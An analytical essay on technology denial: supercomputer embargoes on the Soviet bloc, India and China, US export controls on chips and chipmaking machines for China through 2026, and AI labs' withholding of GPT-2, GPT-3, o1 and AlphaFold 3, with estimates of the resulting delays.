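China had been building supercomputers for decades before the United States blocked Intel's processors. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart trace the effort to 1978, when a military university in Changsha set out to build a computer like the Cray-1. It finished the machine, the Galaxy-1, in 1983. The university, now called the National University of Defense Technology, later used Intel processors to build Tianhe-2, which became the world's fastest computer in June 2013.

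The university planned to use newer Intel chips to raise Tianhe-2's peak speed to about 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) in 2015. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to supply them, and then refused one. In February 2015 the department put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its list of restricted buyers because it believed their machines supported work on nuclear weapons.

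In June 2016 a different Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. It reached 93 petaflops on the ranking's test, nearly three times Tianhe-2's score, and all 40,960 of its main processors were designed in China.

The refusal did not create those processors, which belonged to the ShenWei family. ShenWei chips had been in development since the 2000s and were already running an earlier supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, in 2011. Nobody could have designed, manufactured and installed more than 40,000 new processors in the 22 months after Intel's first warning unless the work was already well under way. The refusal had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2. The university replaced the machine's Intel accelerators (chips that do most of the arithmetic) with a Chinese design, and the upgraded machine entered the ranking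 in June 2018, about three years later than planned.

TaihuLight was also suited to a narrower range of work than its ranking suggests. The TOP500 test solves a huge set of equations in a way that keeps processors busy but puts relatively little load on memory, and TaihuLight's memory was slow for so many processors. On HPCG, a test that moves far more data for each calculation, it reached 0.37 petaflops, while Tianhe-2 reached 0.58. Scientists who tailored their programs to TaihuLight could still do outstanding work. In November 2016, a Chinese team used it to win the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing.

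### Whether refusals created rivals

India offers the best evidence that refusing to sell a computer can create a competitor. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade policy for Cray, told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. By 1993, India's PARAM supercomputer had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. India could also use the machines in its nuclear programme without American safeguards.

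Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own computer. If the aim was to make weapons research slower and more expensive, he had a point, because a PARAM took more effort to use than a Cray. But the United States gave up its ability to watch what Indian scientists ran, which was a real loss because the guards at the weather service had done what Washington wanted.

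But the new industry was small and relied on foreign chips. C-DAC had sold 30 machines by 1996, four of them abroad, when Cray returned to the Indian market with better models. India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* reports that this alarmed the dozen or so Indian institutions that assembled their own machines. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran C-DAC, suspected that the United States now wanted to stop an Indian supercomputer industry from developing. The refusal had protected Indian builders from competition, and they were in trouble when it ended.

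India had also started shortly before the refusal. Its first parallel computer, with four Intel processors, dates from 1986. The dispute over the Cray brought money and urgency, but some of the skill was already there. In China, nearly all of the skill was already there. The embargo did even less to build up a Soviet rival, since the bloc gave up much of its own design work to follow IBM.

### The delay in each case

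Soviet mainframes lagged American ones by seven years, from the first System/360 deliveries in 1965 to the first ES production in 1972. The central estimate that the embargo caused two years of this lag assumes that open sales of chipmaking equipment would have prevented most of the ES programme's three-year slippage. The embargo probably delayed supercomputers for longer, but only a few laboratories would have had one.

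The estimate of India's delay covers general research, since the weather service had a Cray. It starts in 1990, when Cray built the machine for Bangalore. China's delay is measured from the planned upgrade of Tianhe-2 in 2015, because no other country had a computer that fast. Chinese chipmakers could still buy most foreign manufacturing equipment, which the United States began to restrict only after 2018.

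| | Soviet bloc: IBM-type mainframes | India: Cray-class computers for general research | China: supercomputer of about 100 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First holder had it | 1965 (IBM) | 1982 (Cray) | June 2016 (China itself) |
| A second party had it | 1972 (Soviet bloc) | July 1991 (India) | June 2018 (United States) |
| Widely available | From 1965 in the West; mid-1970s in the bloc | By 1996 in India | Not in this period |
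| Delay, low | 0 years, if Soviet planning and manufacturing caused the whole lag | 1 year, if PARAM could do everything the undelivered Cray would have done | 0 years, if TaihuLight came on schedule and met the same needs |
| Delay, central | 2 years, if foreign equipment would have prevented most of the slippage | 3 years, if much research had to wait for new software | 1 year, if TaihuLight replaced the upgrade planned for 2015 |
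| Delay, high | 7 years, if the bloc could have used the design at once | 6 years, if researchers had to wait for Cray's return in 1996 | 3 years, if Tianhe-2's users had to wait for its own upgrade |

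## Chips and chipmaking machines for China, 2018–2026

After the dispute over Tianhe-2, the United States worked from 2018 to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and from 2022 it also restricted the chips that train AI models. These controls keep very little information secret. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, publishes their specifications. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) points out that the basic principles of the most advanced chipmaking machine are also public. Chinese companies lack the machines, their parts and enough people with the tacit knowledge to make them work.

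### What an AI accelerator does

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying numbers by the model's weights and adding up the results. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so an AI accelerator, a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units, can do many of them at the same time. Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To train a large model, a company links thousands of accelerators and runs them for weeks or months.

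The weights also have to travel from memory to the arithmetic units. If a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and uses all of them, the chip must read 100 gigabytes for every word or part of a word the model writes. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes about a fiftieth of a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

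### How EUV lithography works

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense row is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k is a factor that depends on the process and is about 0.3 in a good factory. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus light through a layer of water and are called immersion machines, have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and, in the standard version, an aperture of 0.33:

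DUV: 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

Chipmakers can make finer lines with a DUV machine by printing one set, then another in the gaps. With several passes per layer, they can make chips of the "7-nanometre" generation, a name that no longer matches any measurement on the chip. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which ruins chips.

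EUV light is very hard to work with because air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to operate in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. To produce the light, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The most advanced machines weigh 180 tonnes, and an EUV machine costs around $250 million.

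Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has ever sold EUV machines for commercial chip production, so the United States had to persuade only the Dutch government to keep them out of China. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV came in 2019. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. It forbids its core suppliers to sell EUV parts to anyone else, owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, and bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, in 2013.

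### The controls from 2019 to 2024

SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The United States pressed the Netherlands to stop the sale, and the Dutch government stopped it in 2019. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

The American rules of October 2022 went much further. They restricted chipmaking equipment, stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and limited the performance of the chips China could buy. Like CoCom's performance measures, the limit combined a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processed. Officials multiplied trillions of operations per second by the length of those numbers in bits. They restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more (the H200 scores about 15,800) if the chips could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second.

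Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as its best chip but had slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of connection speed, so the H800 also needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does only about 148 trillion operations per second and scores about 2,400, but has faster memory than the H100, the best chip Nvidia was then selling elsewhere. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them. The United States did not restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until December 2024.

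The Netherlands and Japan added limits on DUV equipment in 2023, but China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Low and colleagues note that Chinese factories can still import one ASML model capable of 7-nanometre production. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would end those imports.

### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China. In July it said sales could resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from them. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

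American licences for Nvidia's H200 chip became available in January 2026. American officials approved more buyers over the following months, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, after Beijing granted import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

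Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

Two days after Kress's statement, the United States closed a gap in its rules. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, which the controls on physical exports did not clearly cover. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million, equivalent to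 about 760 H200s. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

The same rule removed AI model weights from the American export-control list. The Biden administration had added some of them in January 2025 as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce that rule.

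### SMIC's and Huawei's chips

In August 2023 the Chinese electronics company Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker, had started 7-nanometre production in 2018, also with DUV machines. This put SMIC about five years behind. The gap is shorter if measured to 2022, when the analysis firm TechInsights found a SMIC chip of that generation in a bitcoin-mining machine.

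The phone surprised many people in Washington, but SMIC has not moved far beyond that generation of chips since. Low and colleagues report that SMIC has tried to make 5-nanometre chips, but too few of them work. TSMC has reached 2 nanometres. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* calls SMIC's repeated-printing method far more expensive and less efficient than EUV.

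Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, four-fifths as many as Nvidia's H200 and about a third as many as Nvidia's next generation of chips. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips. Its 384-chip system performs about 300,000 trillion operations per second, compared with 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's 72-chip system. Huawei's system uses nearly four times as much electricity.

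Supply is a bigger problem for Huawei than speed. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Huawei's own reported plan for 2026 was only about 600,000 910Cs. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong could do about a quarter more arithmetic than all 600,000 combined. Chris McGuire, a former American official who supports strict controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei produced about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia that year, and that the figure would fall to 2% by 2027.

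Even those figures may overstate what Chinese factories can do. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington that TSMC made more than two million of the processors in Huawei's accelerators before discovering in 2024 that a customer was passing them on to Huawei. Huawei also relied on foreign HBM it had stockpiled before the December 2024 ban. It has since announced its own memory, but Chinese memory makers are still well behind Korean ones.

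### Smuggled and rented chips

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mainly court cases, press reports and online advertisements. If the central figure is right, smuggling alone supplied almost as much computing power in 2024 as Kessler estimated Huawei could make in 2025.

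Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him blaming a "very complicated" supply chain, in which Nvidia sells its chips to companies that build them into computers. His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) says that Nvidia had developed technology to help detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone.

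Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, and Huang said he had not believed it was doing so. The case shows how slowly enforcement can move. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Treasury secretary later complained that the Commerce Department had acted late. BIS (2026), the department's own export-control bureau, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule on remote access.

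Renting let Chinese companies use chips without the risk of smuggling them. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers have used American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Unlike a smuggled chip, a rented one stays where the United States may later be able to cut off access.

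### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

In early 2025 a secret government project in Shenzhen completed a machine that produces EUV light. According to Reuters' sources, copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the retired ASML engineers of Chinese origin whom the project recruited. The recruits worked under false names. China's wider campaign to attract chip experts offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates took old lithography machines apart and put them back together while cameras filmed their desks. Huawei, which coordinates the work, kept its teams isolated from one another to protect the secret. The same kind of isolation had led Soviet computer designers to repeat one another's work.

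The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor and had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. It contains parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon, and its builders had struggled to obtain mirrors as good as Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Both dates refer to the first working chips, which can come many years before profitable mass production. Low and colleagues estimate the remaining time from ASML's own history. They judge the prototype to be about as advanced as the test machines ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. TSMC began mass production of 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, which would put the Chinese equivalent in 2037 to 2039. Their other method assumes China will need 23 years, the time from the start of an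 American EUV consortium in 1997 to 2020. This gives 2038 if China's effort began with an industrial plan in 2015, or 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. They estimate that China will have DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips in quantity between 2032 and 2038.

ASML's history is a single case, and there are good reasons why China might move faster. Its engineers know that ASML tried xenon before settling on tin, so they need not repeat those experiments. They have ample state money, stolen documents and increasingly capable AI to help with software and simulation. But their suppliers are weaker. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals that the country's DUV machines use, and have barely begun work on those for EUV.

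News from 2026 fits a slow timetable better than a fast one. In October a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's first commercial machines needed about 250 watts. The experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, the South Korean professor Ahn Jin-ho, thought such announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that the controls were pointless.

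Progress in DUV looks more substantial. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported in July that a state-backed company had delivered its first five immersion machines for testing in chip factories. A month earlier, Low and colleagues had written that the best sign of progress would be Chinese chipmakers using domestic machines on real wafers. However, these machines are for 28-nanometre chips, and *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five a year, compared with 130 from ASML.

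### Why the models are only months behind

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese AI models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023. That gap is surprisingly small, given that China's chip factories are at least five years behind.

This is partly because an older chip can do the same calculations as a newer one, but more slowly and with more electricity, so a company can make up for worse chips by buying more of them. A developer also needs only enough chips for its own best model, even if the country as a whole is short. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026. Running at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, 10,000 H200s would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. American companies now train on far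 more, but a developer with a large stock of chips can still compete.

Better methods make up for much of the remaining shortage. Suppose they go on halving the computing power a model needs every eight months, as they did up to 2023, and that a Chinese company can use the same methods as an American one but has only 1/R of its computing power. It will reach the American company's present level after about

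8 × log₂(R) months

A company with half the leader's computing power is 8 months behind, and one with a quarter is 16 months behind. The lag is shorter if the company gains more chips in the meantime and longer if the leader keeps its best methods secret. A fourfold disadvantage in computing power therefore causes a much shorter delay than having to build a lithography industry. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs, can shorten the lag further.

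Chip shortages do more damage once many people want to use a model. They also limit the experiments that lead researchers to better methods. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading American ones because it was trained with less computing power. If AI companies come to depend more on running huge numbers of AI agents, China's lag in models could grow closer to its lag in chips.

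### Whether the controls work or speed up substitution

Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from the people trying to overcome them. Three of Reuters' sources said that the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese buyers' willingness to pay smugglers also suggests that the controls work. After seven years without EUV machines, SMIC is still making 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC also first made without EUV.

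One argument that the controls speed up substitution is that Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk their production on domestic tools when they could buy foreign ones freely. One Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a Chinese lithography machine in its factory. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers, and sales of domestic machines for etching, cleaning and coating wafers have risen sharply. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition. Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese accelerator market had fallen from 95% to zero. He argues that America is safer if the whole world builds AI on American technology, although he profits from selling it.

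China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. A Shanghai company set out to build lithography machines in 2002, and the industrial plan of 2015 included EUV. But the effort became much more serious after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The controls delayed Chinese use of EUV, because SMIC would otherwise have bought the machines. But they probably also brought forward the day when a Chinese company can build one, because hardly anyone would have bought a worse Chinese copy if ASML's machines had stayed on sale.

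So far, the controls have delayed China much more than they have led it to produce substitutes in the areas that matter most. Chinese factories make few lithography machines and a small fraction of the world's AI computing power. An executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* called local lithography tools "still a blank spot". But the effect on Chinese policy may be permanent. Beijing left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong while its own companies were short of computing power, which suggests it now values independence above immediate supply. Relaxing the controls would probably not win back the market Nvidia has lost.

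### The delay to lithography, chips and models

The lithography estimate covers the use of EUV in Chinese factories, whoever makes the machines. SMIC had only just begun making 14-nanometre chips when its EUV machine was due in 2019, so it would probably have needed until about 2022 to use the machine commercially. On that assumption, the block had already delayed commercial use by more than four years as of December 2026. The figures below also depend on forecasts of when the delay will end.

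Without export controls, Chinese companies could have bought H100-class AI accelerators in large numbers from late 2022. Since 2025, Beijing's own import limits have caused part of the delay in getting them. The central estimate for AI models assumes that the chip shortage caused about half of the lag in Chinese models, because Chinese developers were already behind when the controls began.

| | Chipmaking with EUV | AI chips of the H100's class in quantity | Leading AI models |
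|---|---|---|---|
| First holder had it | 2019 (TSMC and Samsung, with ASML's machines) | Late 2022 (Nvidia's customers) | Since 2023, usually American companies |
| A second party had it | Not in China by December 2026 | 2025 (China, with Huawei's 910C) | China, about 7 months later on average |
| Widely available | Not by December 2026 | Not in China by December 2026 | Usually within months, as open-weight models |
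| Delay, low | 8 years, if Chinese EUV production starts in 2030 instead of 2022 | 1 year, if weaker, smuggled and rented chips met most needs | 0 years, if Chinese developers would have been just as far behind with more chips |
| Delay, central | 15 years, if it starts in 2037 instead of 2022 | 3 years, if supply improved substantially only in 2025 and 2026 | 0.3 years, if the chip shortage caused half of the lag |
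| Delay, high | 25 years, if it starts in 2044 and SMIC could have used EUV in 2019 | 4 years, if supply was still far too small in December 2026 | 0.6 years, if the chip shortage caused the whole lag |

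## AI models whose methods or weights were withheld, 2019–2025

Since 2019, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have announced several leading models while withholding the weights, the training code or part of the model's output. They kept much less secret than GCHQ or IBM had, because rivals learned from each announcement what was possible and usually got some idea of how to do it.

### GPT-2's staged release

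OpenAI's GPT-2 continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. On 14 February 2019 it published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, along with a paper on the method and some of the training code. It withheld the three larger versions and the training data because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI wanted time to study each size before releasing the next. It released the second version in May and the third, with 774 million parameters, in August. It released the largest on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*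 (2019).

For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about the decision. One senior employee recalled people saying that the company should not release the model before the American elections of November 2018. Staff also wanted to start changing AI researchers' habits while the stakes were still low. Then in January 2019, Google researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon release such models and that a staged release could work only if OpenAI was first.

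The GPT-2 paper gave other researchers most of what they needed to replicate the model. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy of the model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of GPT-2 between OpenAI's August and November releases. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They asked OpenAI for details several times but got no answer, so they had to guess how it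 had cleaned its data. Their model still performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the texts they tested.

Replication also took some tacit knowledge. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a first-hand account of one attempt, describes undocumented problems with Google's AI chips that the writer could solve only by trial and error.

Any one group could end the delay in GPT-2's spread by publishing similar work. Some groups held back, including Grover's developers and the AI company Hugging Face, but Shevlane argues that the field is too scattered to coordinate for long. One leading conference in 2020 accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" could not work once OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions. Other developers had released larger models by November 2019, but OpenAI said it had kept to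 its schedule to give the field a complete test of a staged release.

During the nine-month delay, OpenAI monitored online forums and found people with little technical skill discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no clear case of it. It could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI's research suggested that automatic detectors were right only about 90 to 95% of the time, whereas a working system would need at least 99.9%. The delay produced useful evidence about the risk but no reliable defence. Since little misuse followed the release of the smaller versions, nobody can tell whether withholding the largest one prevented any harm.

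### GPT-3 and its copies

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI's May 2020 paper described the model's design and training in detail, but the company withheld the weights, training code and data. Instead, it sold access to the model on its own servers. Customers sent text and got replies without receiving the weights, and OpenAI could monitor how they used the model.

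The most detailed study of how others caught up with GPT-3 is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier researched in 2022. Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning that they had a similar design and used at least 10^23 operations in training. The other two were clearly weaker. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the study and consulted some 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. Many of the results are Cottier's judgements, given with ranges meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time.

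DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. The South Korean company Naver was the first after OpenAI to announce a GPT-3-like model, HyperCLOVA, in 2021. In May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 that was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests. Researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights, though people often call the model open. By July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a similar model that an international collaboration had trained on a French public supercomputer.

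Computing power was the largest obstacle to copying GPT-3. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $12 million on computing for the final training run and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on its final run and $6 million in total, mainly because it had newer chips and could draw on more public software and research. In a typical project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw data. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, set out to copy GPT-3 but could not get enough chips, and instead produced GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters.

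Skill was the next largest obstacle. Training a model on hundreds of chips at once raises engineering problems that academic researchers don't usually face. Cottier estimated that a team with $10 million for computing needed about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large language models. A team with only $2 million could not afford mistakes and would have needed the staff and equipment of one of the world's best three to seven laboratories. Up to 2022, no university or small company had publicly produced a GPT-3-like model on its own.

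The details that OpenAI withheld mattered much less. Publishing the training code would have saved Meta about two weeks (with a range of one to six) and EleutherAI about two months, because EleutherAI had fewer experienced engineers. The lack of ready-made training data delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks. OpenAI did disclose GPT-3's training settings, which developers otherwise have to find by experiment. Disclosing such settings saves about 8% of the computing cost.

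Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they mainly lacked the insight that a much larger model would be so useful. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 brought their projects forward by about six months (range 1 to 18 months). The evidence is thin, consisting largely of trends in model size and remarks by three researchers. One of them, DeepMind's Geoffrey Irving, said that his colleagues had already begun building larger models when GPT-3 gave them an extra push. But if the estimate is right, the news that GPT-3 worked helped the leading laboratories more than its training code would have helped Meta.

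Developers sometimes delayed publishing their results. Cottier thought OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 by October 2019 and could have published the paper four months sooner. DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to slow the spread of powerful models. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper, but added, "it's months, it doesn't really count".

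OpenAI also tried to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3, and published the paper without its usual blog post. For about six weeks, few people searched for the model online. OpenAI kept the weights private but sold access to the model, and in July 2020 early customers began posting examples of what it could do, including writing working software. Searches then soared.

Cottier warned that many of the estimates could be several times too high or too low, and that all the cases came from one narrow field. The exact numbers of weeks therefore deserve little weight. The ranking of the obstacles is more reliable because their costs differed so much.

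### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company kept the weights and training details secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Hiding the full text kept rivals from training their own models on it. OpenAI did reveal that training a model to reason produced much better answers to hard problems, and that giving it longer to think improved them further.

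Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. The company published the weights and a paper on the training method, and let users read the model's full reasoning.

How close R1 came to o1 depends on the test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined several tests popular at the time and found R1 about 12 points behind on a 100-point scale. DeepSeek closed that gap with an improved version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, the improved R1 scored 139.6, compared with 134.6 for o1-preview and 140.6 for the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks on which no open-weight model had matched o1-preview's advance after 11 months.

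Secrecy probably caused only a small part of this lag. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think. DeepSeek would also have needed time to train and test a model even with full instructions. When Meta and EleutherAI copied GPT-3, the missing details delayed each by two weeks to two months. OpenAI disclosed less about o1 than about GPT-3, but DeepSeek had a strong team, so a reasonable guess is that full instructions would have saved it about two months.

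### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including some drugs. The company published it in *Nature* in May 2024 with a detailed description of the method but without the code. Researchers could make a limited number of predictions a day on a free website, but not for commercial work. Google DeepMind had a commercial reason for these limits, because it had developed the model with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs.

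In November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 and began giving the weights to academics on request. Academics waited at most six months for the full model, and those who could do their work on its website lost little in the meantime. Companies still could not use the weights commercially.

### Measuring the gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones in general, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no other model had been clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

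A model's score is uncertain because it depends on which tests the index includes. Epoch AI therefore recalculated the scores many times from random selections of the results. It counted an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If it had instead required the open model to have the higher actual score, the gap in 2026 would have been six months instead of four.

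Another analysis from 2026 compared models on 17 tests, eight of which kept their questions private. It measured how long open models took to match each score a closed model had reached. The gap was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models more often train on questions similar to those in the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Private tests can underrate Chinese models, however. To keep the questions secret, testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

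The measured gap also depends on the starting date. Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January and a better one on 1 March, and an open model matches the January one on 1 May. Counting from the January release gives a gap of four months. Epoch AI's method gives two, because it counts from the last day the open model would have been level with the best model, at the end of February. If nobody releases another open model, Epoch AI's figure grows daily, reaching five months by 1 August. Measuring the gap only on days when a new open model appears misses that growth.

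Some estimates of how far open models trail closed ones are low partly because they measure the gap only when a new open model takes the lead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By that method the gap was 3.4 months in June 2026, down from a peak of 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. The analysis of 17 tests found the gap at its narrowest only a month after that peak, when DeepSeek released R1. A single release can therefore change the estimated gap sharply, and claims about a trend depend heavily on the tests and dates an analyst chooses.

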